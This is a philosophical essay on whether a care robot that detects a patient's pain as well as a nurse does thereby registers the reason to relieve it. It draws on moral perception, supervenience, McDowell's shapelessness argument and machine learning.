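# Whether Detecting What Humans Detect Is Enough for an Artificial System to Register Reasons for Action

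## What the question asks, and the distinctions it rests on

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of someone's doing something. For example, a patient's pain is a reason to relieve it, and the fact that the milk has gone off is a reason to pour it away. People notice such reasons mostly by looking and listening, and machines with cameras and microphones can now detect much of what human eyes and ears detect. This raises the question of whether a machine that detected everything a human detects in a situation would thereby register the reasons the situation gives for acting. The question belongs partly to the theory of reasons and partly to the philosophy of perception and of artificial agents. It also matters in practice to people who build machines to act among humans. *NoRA* (2026), which proposes a way to test how AI systems choose actions in scenes viewed from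 a first-person camera, starts from the demand that such systems understand how people and surroundings provide "moral and other reasons to act".

A nurse and a care robot are standing beside a hospital bed. The patient grimaces and holds her side. The robot's sensors can pick up any difference in the patient's face, posture or breathing that the nurse can. Both detect that the patient is in pain, and either could give her the painkiller within reach. The nurse sees a reason to do so. Does the robot also register that reason?

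A simple argument says yes:

1. Humans register reasons by perceptually detecting properties of the situation.
2. The robot has the same detection capacities as humans.
3. So the robot registers the same reasons.

To detect a property, here, is to be in states that vary reliably with whether the property is present. The robot detects pain if some internal state of it switches on when patients hurt and stays off when they don't, even if that state responds to their grimaces rather than to the pain directly. This requirement is easy to meet. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, gives the example of tree rings, which reliably track a tree's age, though nobody supposes that the tree knows how old it is. To register a reason is to take in a consideration as bearing on what to do. This definition leaves open whether detection is enough for registering a reason, since that is the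 question under discussion.

The objection to the simple argument is that a system can detect that the patient is in pain without being aware that her pain counts in favour of doing anything. Unless the robot also has that awareness, it has detected the pain but not registered the reason.

Someone who objects in this way can accept step 2. Their objection is to how step 1 uses the word "by". The conclusion follows only if detection is all there is to registering a reason, and "by" doesn't imply that. Robert Audi's *Moral Perception Defended* (2015) compares perception with action, using the example of greeting someone by raising a hand. But people often raise a hand without greeting anyone. Likewise, the nurse may register the reason by detecting the pain, but only given something else that she has and the robot lacks.

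A defender of the argument might answer that the nurse perceives the extra element too, because she sees the patient's pain and also sees that it calls for relief. Philosophers discuss a version of this idea as moral perception, the supposed capacity to perceive moral properties, or to notice morally relevant ones, through the senses. If humans have this capacity, step 1 is easier to defend, but step 2 now needs a defence, since sensors that detect pain as well as the nurse does may not detect that it calls for relief. Audi himself thinks the capacity requires more than eyesight. He argues that a bystander who watches a man slash the tyres of someone else's car can see the wrongdoing, but only with at least some grasp of what it means to destroy another person's property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out two objections to the idea that humans have this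 capacity, along with replies to both: moral properties cannot cause anything and so cannot cause perceptions, and there is no way that wrongness looks. The defender can choose either reading of "detect" but has to use the same one in both steps.

Coetsee makes a point about people that is very close to the objection. Silas sees his cousin punch a man in the eye and realises that the man is in great pain. He enters the same state when he sees a theft or a murder, so the state tracks moral reasons quite reliably. But he feels only that the scene is weird, and that is why he tries to stop the fight. Coetsee concludes that a person can track the features that ground moral reasons without noticing their moral import for action. Still, Silas treats the scene as bearing on what to do, or he would not step in. He misses the moral reason, but it would take a further argument to show that he has registered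 no reason at all.

### The pain, the reason and the motive

Three things in the bedside case are easy to confuse. The reason-giving property is the feature of the situation that supplies the reason, here the patient's being in pain. The normative fact is that her being in pain counts in favour of giving her the painkiller. The third is the reason for which the nurse acts, if she acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in defining a normative reason as a consideration that "counts in favour of" someone's acting in a certain way. Most philosophers hold that such considerations are facts. In the nurse's case, the normative reason is that the patient is in pain. The normative fact is about that reason, and it relates the pain to an action and to someone who could perform it. So someone could conceivably know all about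 the pain without seeing that it counts in favour of giving the painkiller, and the objection depends on this possibility.

A reason can count in favour of an action without requiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humour is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on how the two compare. Similarly, if the patient had a dose an hour ago, that counts against giving her another, but her pain still counts in favour. A robot that rightly withheld the drug might still have registered the reason to give it.

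Reasons can also exist when nobody has registered them. In Judith Thomson's example, retold in the encyclopedia, flipping the light switch at home will, through a freak coincidence, badly burn the neighbour. That fact seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, though no one could have foreseen it. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if she knows or could know it. On the more common view, the patient's pain is a reason to relieve it whether or not anyone is in the room, and the robot's task would be to detect a reason that already exists. Whether it would be a reason for the robot, as well as for the nurse, depends on what reasons are.

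A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on. If the nurse gives the painkiller because the patient is in pain, her motivating reason is also a normative one. If she gives it because her supervisor is watching, the pain still favours what she does, but she isn't acting on it. When an agent is mistaken, a motivating reason may not be a normative one. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, though she has been faithful. Similarly, if a nurse gives the drug to a patient who is faking pain, the pain she acts on does not exist, though her belief in it explains what she did.

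Explanatory reasons explain why an agent behaves as it does, whether or not the agent acts in the light of them. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) gives the example of missing a lecture by oversleeping. The oversleeping explains the absence, but the sleeper did not stay away in the light of it. Robots clearly have explanatory reasons, since their programming and the state of their surroundings explain their behaviour. "The pain reading crossed the threshold" may completely and correctly explain why the robot handed over the painkiller. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour its action, and an explanation in terms of thresholds does not settle that by itself.

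### What registering a reason does not include

Reasons for action need not be moral. *Can affordances be reasons* gives the example of a thirsty person, for whom the fact that there is something to drink in the fridge is a reason to go there. Similarly, the fact that the ward floor is wet is a reason for the nurse to walk round it. Such reasons are easy to overlook because much of the writing on machines and reasons is about moral reasons and moral agency. If some requirement holds for moral reasons, it may not hold for non-moral ones. In the painkiller case, the reason to relieve the pain is a moral one if anything is, but it is also the sort of everyday practical reason that a nurse acts on without thinking about morality.

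Registering a reason also differs from being moved by it. An exhausted nurse can recognise that her patient needs a drug and still stay in her chair. On Audi's reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan, the priest and the Levite who pass the injured man either lack moral perception or have it and follow a contrary motive. A witness on the road could not tell which. A system can also do what a reason supports without registering the reason. A dispenser on a timer, for example, may deliver a painkiller at the right moment with no sensitivity to the patient. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and human practices, reports a sceptical view in the literature that present AI systems at best act in accordance with reasons and never for them.

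Not everyone would accept that a system can register a reason without being moved by it. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz 2016) describes psychopaths as people who can tell right from wrong as others do but feel no motivation to act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, conclude that psychopaths do not make genuine moral judgments, while externalists think that they do make them but do not care. An internalist who took the same view of registering reasons would say that the robot needs some motivation to relieve the pain before it can count as having registered the moral reason to do so.

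Responsibility is also a separate matter. If the robot withholds the drug and the patient suffers, people will ask whom to blame, and the robot might have registered the reason without being an appropriate target of blame. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) makes a similar distinction. Lu proposes to credit an AI system with an ethics of its own if it has certain capacities for moral reasoning, intention and reflection, defined by what the system can do, and leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

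### Four things "awareness" might mean

The objection is that the robot lacks awareness. "Awareness" has at least four senses here, and people often misunderstand one another because they switch between them.

1. Awareness of the property: taking in that the patient is in pain.
2. Awareness that the property is a reason: grasping, in some sense still to be specified, that her pain counts in favour of giving the painkiller.
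3. Access consciousness: a state's being available for use in reasoning, memory and the control of action.
4. Phenomenal consciousness: there being something it is like to be in a state.

Audi illustrates the first sense with a dog. The dog can see a deed that is wrong without seeing its wrongness, because it only has to see the deed. If awareness of a property just means detecting it, the robot has such awareness by stipulation.

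Jen Semler, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes the first two senses with an example in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Aleks is walking home and can take a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one, on which nobody gets hurt. Noticing the injury as morally relevant is a different capacity from deeming it a consideration against the short path. Semler adds the reverse case of a person who knows that causing pain is a reason not to act but has trouble reading faces and so fails to spot the pain. Such a person would be a poor model for the robot's sensors, yet might have just what the objector says the robot is missing. Semler counts both capacities, along with the ability to change one's decisions as the reasons change, as parts of reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and adjust action to them across a range of situations. Philosophers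 disagree about what awareness in the second sense consists in, for instance whether one must believe that the pain is a reason or need only treat it as one when deciding.

The distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness comes from the philosopher Ned Block. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) defines a state as access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. The robot's pain reading meets this definition if its planning and speech systems can use the reading, but not if the reading goes into a log that no other part of the robot opens. Such access is not enough for awareness of a reason, because the robot might report the pain and use it to predict how badly the patient will sleep without ever weighing it in favour of the painkiller.

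Phenomenal consciousness is a matter of experience, such as pain hurting or the sight of it being distressing. Semler illustrates the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human that works in all the same ways but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off the stove but feels nothing. Having experiences does not guarantee awareness of a reason. Silas has many experiences but, if Coetsee is right, does not appreciate the man's pain as a moral reason. One of the main disputes about machines is whether anything could be aware of a reason without having experiences.

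Some researchers would not accept the list as it stands. *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024) describes some who deny that phenomenal consciousness is separate from access consciousness, and others who think access consciousness is impossible without phenomenal consciousness. If either group is right, the zombie is not a real possibility, and a robot with access consciousness would have phenomenal consciousness too.

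### Three answers about the robot

One answer is that detection is enough. On this view, the robot detects the patient's pain as well as the nurse does, and detecting the pain is the same thing as registering the reason it supplies. Frank and Klincewicz describe a related but more ambitious idea, a "moral microscope" that would detect moral properties themselves, perhaps including some that humans miss. In 2016 they thought building one was far beyond the engineering of the time. The simple argument requires much less, since its robot only has to detect the pain.

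The second answer is that a system must also be aware of the reason, and that machines lack this awareness. Several of the sceptics about artificial moral agency in Semler's survey attribute the lack to missing consciousness. Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" that are not responsive to reasons. But a sceptic need not appeal to consciousness. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) sets consciousness aside as intractable and argues that systems built to optimise an objective can only mimic responsiveness to norms, because of how they are controlled.

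The third answer, which Semler holds, is that awareness of the reason is needed and that a machine could have it. Semler argues that an agent recognises something as a reason if the information features as a reason when the agent evaluates its possible actions, and that this doesn't require experience. This is a claim about what someone could build, and Semler explicitly avoids committing to the view that existing AI systems have even the concepts involved.

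## The view that detecting the right properties is enough

One argument that detection is enough starts with the nurse's abilities. She has eyes, ears and hands, and she has learned to sort what she perceives with them. She can tell a grimace of pain from a grimace at a bad joke, and a patient who needs somebody now from one who can wait. She has no additional organ for detecting reasons. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, describes a witness to a stabbing who sees the dagger and the blood and hears the victim begging. The wrongness of the killing has no colour, smell or weight, yet the witness rightly judges that the killing is wrong. If the witness has only senses and ways of sorting what they deliver, the judgement has to come from those. A robot with the same senses and ways of sorting would then have everything that humans use to make such judgements.

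This parity argument improves on the simple argument, which was vague about what a capacity to detect includes. A newborn baby has working eyes and ears but registers nothing about painkillers, so sense organs are not enough. The parity argument also counts learning as part of the capacity.

The weak point of the parity argument is its claim that humans have nothing beyond the ability to detect the right properties. Tsu notes that some philosophers credit people with a rational capacity that grasps moral truths much as it grasps mathematical ones, though a machine would not obviously lack a capacity modelled on mathematics. The nurse's own life is more of a problem for the argument, because she has been in pain, she wants things, and other people have looked after her. A defender might say that all this helped her learn to sort situations but plays no part in the sorting she does now, just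 as a swimmer who learned with armbands no longer needs them. If the defender instead says that it is part of the sorting, then a robot with the same sorting would also need something like wants and pains, and the argument would have very little bearing on robots that lack them. So the parity argument supports the detection view only if a machine can acquire the nurse's ways of sorting without living anything like her life.

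### The moral microscope

The parity argument treats the robot and the nurse as equals but doesn't explain what either of them detects. Moral realists hold that moral properties exist regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Naturalist realists add that these properties are part of the natural world, as heat and infection are. Frank and Klincewicz cite one such naturalist, Nicholas Sturgeon, for the claim that moral properties also have effects. On such a view, the night staff's cruelty might explain why their patients stop ringing the bell.

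If that is right, it answers the objection that nobody can perceive moral properties because they don't cause anything. It also means that instruments could detect moral properties, since instruments detect most things by their effects. A thermometer responds to what heat does to mercury, and a device that responded reliably to what cruelty does to patients would be detecting cruelty in much the same way.

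People could use the moral microscope that Frank and Klincewicz describe to test hypotheses about right and wrong, as doctors use an ordinary microscope to confirm or reject a hypothesis about an infection. Besides picking up effects that people miss, it might avoid distortions in human judgement, such as the way people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

If the device gave an answer to "Should the nurse give the drug now?" that surprised everyone, people could check it, according to Frank and Klincewicz, only by comparing it with their other values, principles and judgements about cases, adjusting each in light of the rest until they fit together. Philosophers call this process wide reflective equilibrium. It relies on the same human judgement that the device was supposed to improve on, so people would have to use their own considered opinions to decide whether the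 answer was a discovery or a fault. Doctors who doubt a microscope, by contrast, can also see whether the treatment works.

This is a serious worry for anyone who wants to build a moral microscope and rely on it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that detection is enough, because a device can detect something even if no one can confirm that it does. The worry also matters most when the device is meant to outperform people, since a care robot that only has to match a good nurse can be compared with good nurses.

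Antirealists reject the comparison with a microscope because they think moral properties come from people's beliefs, attitudes and emotional reactions, rather than existing independently for an instrument to detect. Frank and Klincewicz suggest that an antirealist engineer could still build something like a weather-forecasting model, which takes in a situation and predicts the judgement a person would make, including any flaws in it. An antirealist can also agree that the robot detects the patient's pain, since realists and antirealists both accept that pain exists.

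### Supervenience and the pattern argument

A second argument for the detection view rests on supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Nearly all moral philosophers accept some version of this principle, and the argument does not depend on moral properties having effects. If two patients are alike in every non-moral respect, including their pain, wishes, histories and what the drug would do to them, then a moral reason to give the drug to one means there is also a moral reason to give it to the other. So if the nurse is right to treat two patients differently, some non-moral difference between the cases accounts for it, and a system that detected every non-moral difference would have detected that one.

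Not all of these differences can be perceived, however. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, gives the example of a remark containing a racial dog whistle, a phrase that sounds harmless unless one knows the relevant social background and how people have come to use it. A listener with perfect hearing could miss what is wrong with it. The nurse needs this background knowledge as much as the robot does, so the example is no objection to parity. But even on the most favourable view of detection, a robot that detected everything a human *perceives* in a situation would also need the background knowledge that people have.

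A deeper gap is that supervenience guarantees that ordinary facts fix the moral ones, but not that anyone could work out how. Similarly, a telephone subscriber's identity may fix their number, but knowing a thousand subscribers and their numbers won't help anyone work out the next one. If morality were like that, a machine could detect every ordinary feature of a new case and still be unable to work out what there was reason to do.

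Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that morality cannot be like that. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* they begin with the way that ordinary information drives moral judgement. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. Finally she learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to her first judgement. Their main argument, as Tsu reports it, can be set out in four steps:

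1. People learn to use words such as "right" and "wrong" although their minds are finite.
2. They can apply these words competently to new cases, and there is no limit to the number of possible cases.
3. A finite mind could do this only if the cases had something in common, describable in non-moral terms, that it could latch on to.
4. So there is a pattern in the non-moral features of the cases.

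A defender of detection will add that a machine could in principle recognize any pattern that a human mind can. On this view, the nurse's ability to see that pain calls for relief is a kind of pattern recognition, which the robot could have too. Pattern recognition also explains how she can see this in patients she has never met, which supervenience alone does not explain.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "describable in non-moral terms" in step 3. People who are good at applying a word must be going by something, but it doesn't follow that a person with no moral outlook could describe it. McDowell's argument, below, relies on this point.

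### Attention tuned to what matters

A person can fail to notice a pattern that is in plain view. In Laurence Blum's example, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two heavy shopping bags. John sees her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Joan's eyesight may be no better than John's, so something else may explain why she notices the discomfort and he doesn't.

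Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, answer that Joan's attention goes to different things. They claim that the mechanisms of perceptual attention tend to be sensitive to "moral difference-makers", the features of a situation that matter morally, such as someone's wincing in pain. They also claim that these patterns of attention influence moral judgement, so that changing what people attend to can change what they decide. Joan sees discomfort, an ordinary property that stands out for her. Neither claim implies that anyone literally sees wrongness.

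In one of several experiments that Vance and Werner draw on, Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, close to the limit of what people can consciously see. Participants identified moral words such as "victim" and "evil" faster and more often than non-moral words of similar length and frequency. The effect remained after the experimenters controlled for how positive, extreme or arousing the words were. This is some evidence that moral material gets priority, but recognizing the word "victim" is very different from noticing that someone is a victim. Critics, including Firestone and Scholl, also dispute how to interpret such results.

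In a more relevant experiment by Teoh and colleagues, participants chose whether to accept ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. When they had 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or at the other person's. When they had 10 seconds, the first look made no difference. In some trials the experimenters randomly made participants look at one payoff first, and the effect on generosity did not depend on which payoff they would have preferred to look at. This is good evidence for the second claim, that attention influences moral decisions, but weaker evidence for the first, because it does not show that attention naturally goes to what matters.

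In a study of cheating by Hochman and colleagues, participants had to say which side of a screen had more dots, but on some trials they earned more by choosing a particular side, whether or not it was the right answer. On those trials they looked less at the gaps that would have shown them the right answer. Vance and Werner treat the gaps as moral difference-makers, because the gaps determined whether an answer was cheating. If Vance and Werner are right, people's attention responds to what matters morally, but the response can be to look at it less.

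All this makes the detection view more plausible as psychology. Some of what people praise as moral insight may just be looking in the right place. There is no obvious reason a machine couldn't do that, and Vance and Werner mention that computer vision models already use attention in recognising things. A robot that reliably noticed a patient's wince among the monitors and the visitors' coats would have learned part of what a good nurse knows.

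But their proposal also depends on what happens after attention, because Joan has to do something with the woman's discomfort once she has noticed it. Hutton argues that attention supplies only non-moral facts, and that no number of these will yield a moral judgement unless the person has some other way of becoming aware of moral properties. Hutton proposes emotion. A defender can reply with the pattern argument. If a pattern links the non-moral facts to the moral ones, a system that had learned it could get from one to the other. The reply therefore depends on whether the pattern exists in a form that such a system could learn.

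### The patient who wants to stay awake

Suppose the patient is dying and her son is on his way to the hospital. This morning she asked the staff to keep her alert until she has said goodbye to him. The painkiller would make her drowsy. On most evenings that is a reason to give her the drug, because she sleeps badly, but this evening it is a reason not to. The robot cannot tell the difference from her face.

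Her pain is harder to classify. One could say that it still favours giving her the drug but her wish outweighs it. Or one could say that, because she has chosen to bear the pain for the sake of the visit, it no longer favours giving her this drug at all, though it may well favour sitting with her or finding a drug that won't make her sleepy. Philosophers who take the second view are holists about reasons, who think a feature can be a reason for an act in one context and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Their opponents look for an underlying reason that stays constant. They would say, for instance, that the reason to give the drug on other evenings is the rest she wants, not drowsiness as such.

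The patient's request also shows that not everything relevant is in view. Werner (2019), in *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, discusses Elijah Chudnoff's example of someone who sees a car parked next to a fire hydrant. She can see how close the car is to the hydrant, but she also has to know the law to know that the car is illegally parked. Werner concludes that people can perceive many properties that count for or against an act, but probably not what someone ought to do all things considered. This would suit a modest version of the detection view, in which the robot at the bedside could detect that there is a reason to relieve the pain and leave the decision about the drug to a system that also knows about this morning's request.

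Still, it is unclear how many such things the system would have to know about. Tsu points out that even the colour of someone's shoelaces can matter morally, if he has promised his girlfriend to wear the yellow ones. Conversely, a feature that usually matters, such as pain, may not matter much in a particular case. The needle hurts when a nurse takes blood for a cholesterol test, but nobody involved needs to treat this as a moral issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part".

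The natural reply is to make the rules longer. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that a reason's force can change with context, but hold that the exceptions are finite and can be written into the rule. Tsu tries this with promises. The fact that an act would keep a promise counts in its favour, unless the promise was coerced, though it still counts if the coercion was to protect innocent people. But a promise to kill a friend's enemy has no force either, nor does a promise that the other person has asked you to forget, and promises are only one of the many things that matter. Tsu doubts that any human mind could manage the full set of rules. A computer might have less trouble, since it can store lists too long for a person to remember. So context-dependence alone doesn't defeat the detection view. It would be a much bigger problem if no list of non-moral features, however long, could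 capture what the cases have in common.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argues for something like this view in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He discusses words such as "courageous" and "cruel", which both describe an act and evaluate it. His opponents think that the description and the evaluation can be separated. Allan Gibbard, for example, imagines a tribe called the Kumi who use the word "gopa". They first observe that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, which makes the act gopa, and then they glory in it. If evaluative words worked like this, a visitor could learn to apply "gopa" as well as the Kumi do without feeling any urge to glory in such killings.

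McDowell denies that a visitor could do this with the evaluative words people actually use. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* quotes the central passage. If description and evaluation could be separated, an outsider could know which acts a community would call courageous "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell thinks an outsider could not know this, because the admiration helps determine which acts the word covers.

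Croom illustrates the point with a definition of courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in peace in a hospital full of crying babies might slap each of them until they stop. He shows strength and determination of a sort, but nobody would call him courageous. One could amend the definition to exclude acts that are foolish or degrading, but then people would have to make evaluations to apply it.

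Suppose, similarly, that an outsider has a complete record of every movement on the ward and wants to learn what the nurses call "considerate". Drawing the curtain round one bed was considerate, and so was leaving it open round another, because that patient is frightened of being alone. It was considerate to wake one patient and to let another sleep. Someone who understands what the nurses care about will have no trouble judging the next case. But on McDowell's view, there may be no way for the outsider to group the considerate acts by movement alone, however long the record gets. Philosophers say that the considerate acts are shapeless at the non-evaluative level, or that nobody could codify them in non-evaluative rules.

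This is compatible with supervenience. A considerate act always differs from an inconsiderate one in some ordinary way, but not necessarily in the same kind of way each time. But it conflicts with step 3 of the pattern argument. McDowell can agree that finite people learn the word, because he thinks they learn it by growing up in a community and coming to see what its members see in these acts. A robot that merely detects would be in the outsider's position.

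Croom describes the competent speaker as someone who shares the community's perspective, but the passage from McDowell requires only an attempt to make sense of it. People can often make sense of concerns they don't share. A con man may know exactly what his victims admire, and imitate it, without admiring it himself. If understanding is enough, the robot needs a good model of human concerns, which is much more than a pain detector but isn't obviously something a machine could never have. If the robot has to share the concerns, the requirement is much harder to meet, but the con man example makes it doubtful that one needs to share them to apply the words correctly.

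Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors not specific to evaluative terms can explain shapelessness. If so, learning to use "considerate" may be hard for a machine in the same way as learning other words.

### Machines that learn from examples

Graff argued in 2024 that the main proposed kinds of artificial moral agent lack full moral sensitivity, roughly the ability to recognise which features matter, and how, in all sorts of situations. One can argue for this conclusion from McDowell's premises by considering each of the two usual ways of building such an agent.

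Some designs give the machine explicit moral rules. If reasons change with context and the exceptions cannot all be written down, those rules will eventually give the wrong answer. For example, a machine with a rule to relieve pain might give a sedating drug to a patient who wanted to stay awake to say goodbye, because the rule's author did not foresee that case.

Other designs have the machine learn from examples, but any finite set of examples can be extended to new cases in more than one way. If the considerate nurses in the training data all speak softly, the machine may learn that being considerate means being quiet, and then whisper to a patient who is hard of hearing. Human learners could make the same mistake, but they mostly don't, because they share interests and reactions with the people who teach them. McDowell, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says that their sensitivity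 is embedded in a "form of life". If a machine doesn't share this form of life, nothing ensures that it will extend the examples as humans do.

The argument against rules is fairly persuasive, at least for rules that people could write by hand. The argument against learning is weaker. It shows that examples don't guarantee the right generalisation, but not that a machine will fail to reach it. With more varied examples, including some with patients who are hard of hearing, the machine can stop equating considerate with quiet. Other mistaken generalisations will always be possible, as they are for children.

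The philosophers who defend McDowell's side have also helped make the case for learning machines. To explain how people perceive what matters without following rules, Tsu adopts Paul Churchland's view that the brain is a network of neurons that learns prototypes, which are clusters of features that typical members of a category more or less share. A new case counts as morally salient if it is similar enough to the prototype, even if no single feature is common to all the cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that this is still a pattern, since one could list the central features and say that a case qualifies if it has some of them. Tsu objects that such a list cannot explain why one qualifying case may be more typical than another.

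Tsu may well be right that prototypes aren't lists, but a network's response to a new case still depends on the features fed into it and the strengths of its connections. Even if no one could state a rule, a physical process sorts the cases, and artificial neural networks use the same general kind of process. So if Churchland has correctly described how humans do without rules, the lack of rules is no reason to think machines can't do the same. An artificial network might still need something like a human upbringing to learn the right prototypes, but that would be a claim about how it has to be trained.

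Systems that learn from very large amounts of human writing are also in a different position from McDowell's outsider, who had a list of acts and no access to the concerns behind them. People who write about their lives call acts considerate, but they also say why, argue about difficult cases, and complain about people who got it wrong. A language model trained on this writing has a great deal of evidence about what people care about, though only as they put it into words. The model could still be called an outsider, but McDowell's argument does not settle whether it could apply the concept correctly to new cases, because the argument was about someone who had not even tried to make sense of the community's admiration.

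Experiments could help by giving a system pairs of cases that differ only in a detail that reverses the force of a consideration, such as the patient's request to stay awake, and other pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of her blanket. Its answers should change only in the first sort of pair. The cases would have to be unlike those in its training data, so that it couldn't rely on memory. Consistent success would be strong evidence that the system can extend evaluative terms to new cases, and a sceptic who still called it an outsider would have to give up the claim that outsiders can't do this. Failures that no competent nurse would make would support Graff. But even a perfect score would only measure how the system sorts acts, and someone could still deny that sorting them correctly is the same as seeing that anything counts in their favour.

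## The objection that a system must also be aware of the reason

A system might label every act on the ward correctly as considerate or inconsiderate and do nothing with the labels except store them. It would sort the acts as well as any nurse, yet many people would hesitate to say that it saw a reason to be considerate. The objection to the detection view turns this hesitation into an argument:

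1. To register a reason is to take in a consideration as bearing on what to do.
2. A system takes in a consideration in this way only if it is aware, in some sense, that the consideration counts in favour of doing something.
3. A system can detect a property that gives a reason, such as a patient's pain, without being aware that the property counts in favour of doing anything.
4. So a system can detect the property without registering the reason.

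No philosopher seems to have put the objection in exactly this form. It combines Audi's distinction between two ways of perceiving a wrongful act with claims about machines that both Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, and critics of autonomous weapons make.

Step 1 repeats the definition of registering a reason, so the dispute is about steps 2 and 3. Step 4 is compatible with a robot that both detects the pain and is aware of the reason, so anyone who thinks that machines never have such awareness needs a further argument.

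### What the dog misses

In one of Audi's examples, a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she has embarrassed him. A dog lying nearby would see the tea, the hand and the flinch about as well as a guest would. On Audi's account, the guest would see the wrongness of the deed, but the dog would see only the deed, much as someone can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty.

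According to Audi, people who perceive a wrong normally have a felt sense of connection between the wrong and the features that make it wrong. He describes a queue for food aid in which a small family gets a bigger box than the larger families around it. An observer who senses the injustice will tend to believe that the distribution is wrong *because* it gives more to a family whose need is no greater. A dog could see all the boxes and families without sensing that connection.

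The dog is an imperfect example for the objector, though, because it may still register some reasons even if it misses the wrongness. Himma holds in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that dogs and people can both act but only people can deliberate on reasons. Yet a dog that smells meat in the kitchen and gets up seems to treat the smell as bearing on what to do, whether or not it deliberates. So the dog supports step 3 for moral reasons but not for reasons in general.

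Simple devices are better examples. Werner imagines a light that flashes whenever a cat is lying on a mat a hundred miles away, to show that someone who watches the light doesn't thereby see the cat. The light itself detects the cat, but nobody would say that it registers a reason to feed the cat. Semler discusses a robotic vacuum cleaner that steers round people. It is in a sense sensitive to something that matters morally, a person who might get hurt, but it responds to a chair leg in the same way.

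Better detectors would not close the gap between detecting the patient's pain and being aware of a reason to act. In a 2013 review of Audi's book, Antti Kauppinen explains Audi's distinction between seeing a flower, seeing it to be yellow, and seeing that it is yellow. A robot could do the equivalent of all three with the pain, and also detect its location, severity and cause, without detecting anything about what to do.

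It may not help to let the robot perceive subtler features either. Jonathan Dancy's 2010 reply to Audi, also called *Moral Perception*, questions some of Audi's assumptions. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, quotes Dancy as claiming to perceive the rudeness of a gesture, the caring nature of a response, and its being someone's turn. One can accept all this and still hold that people may perceive the features that give reasons without perceiving that they are reasons. Suppose two children at a board game both see that it is Anna's turn. One takes this as a reason to pass her the dice. The other only uses it to predict whose hand will move next, and does not take it to count in favour of doing anything.

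People can also recognise a reason when there is nothing in front of them to detect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a challenge from Hutton and Wodak, who point out that people form justified moral beliefs by reading about the brutality of slavery or imagining a runaway trolley. Similarly, a nurse who reads tomorrow's admission notes can see a reason to order painkillers before the patients arrive. A defender of the parity argument could plausibly reply that she is sorting written descriptions of patients in the same ways she usually sorts the patients themselves.

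### Two robots with the same detectors

Suppose two robots with identical detectors are standing at a patient's bedside. When the patient grimaces, both go into the same internal state, but one fetches the painkiller while the other records the time and severity of the pain in a file. If detecting the pain is enough to register the reason, the logging robot has registered the reason as well as the fetching robot has. That is hard to believe, so the logging robot seems to lack something that registering the reason requires.

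The fact that a robot brings the painkiller is poor evidence that it has registered the reason to do so. An engineer could make the logging robot do what the fetching robot does by running a cable from its pain reading to its arm, so that any reading above six out of ten makes the arm pick up the drug. But a cable can also connect a smoke detector to a sprinkler, and few people would say that the sprinkler system registers a reason to put out fires. If adding the cable isn't enough for the logging robot to register the reason, it isn't enough for the fetching robot either, which may work in exactly the same way.

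A system that detects a patient's pain but doesn't act on it may lack motivation rather than awareness of the reason. A robot that logs pain might compare its options, count the patient's pain in favour of giving her the drug, and still not give it because another goal outweighs that reason. Semler suggests that a machine whose training goals conflicted with its moral reasons might resemble someone with a severe addiction who can't overcome the urge. The robot would seem to have registered the reason and failed to act on it, much as an exhausted nurse might, even though it would behave just like a robot that merely records the pain.

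One could tell these logging robots apart by reintroducing the patient's request to stay awake for her son. The robot that weighs her pain should then rate the drug lower, and may start to favour something else, such as moving her pillows. The robot that merely records will write down the same number. One could also ask each robot which facts bear on whether to give the drug, but a good answer would be weak evidence by itself. Semler describes a chatbot that can apply the concept of a moral norm on request, correctly saying "moral" when someone asks what kind of norm a broken promise violates, but cannot pick up on such features when they come up in conversation.

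So the merely recording robot's pain reading affects the arm through the cable, but the robot does not use the reading to decide what to do. Podschwadek similarly restricts his discussion of artificial moral agents to machines that can form beliefs and then reflect on and revise them. He excludes "mere carriers of information", and he counts self-driving cars among these.

An objector might say that even the robot that weighs the pain isn't aware that the pain counts in favour of the drug. That may be right, but the contrast between fetching and logging can't show it, because the robot that weighs the pain may do either. The objector would have to say what else awareness involves.

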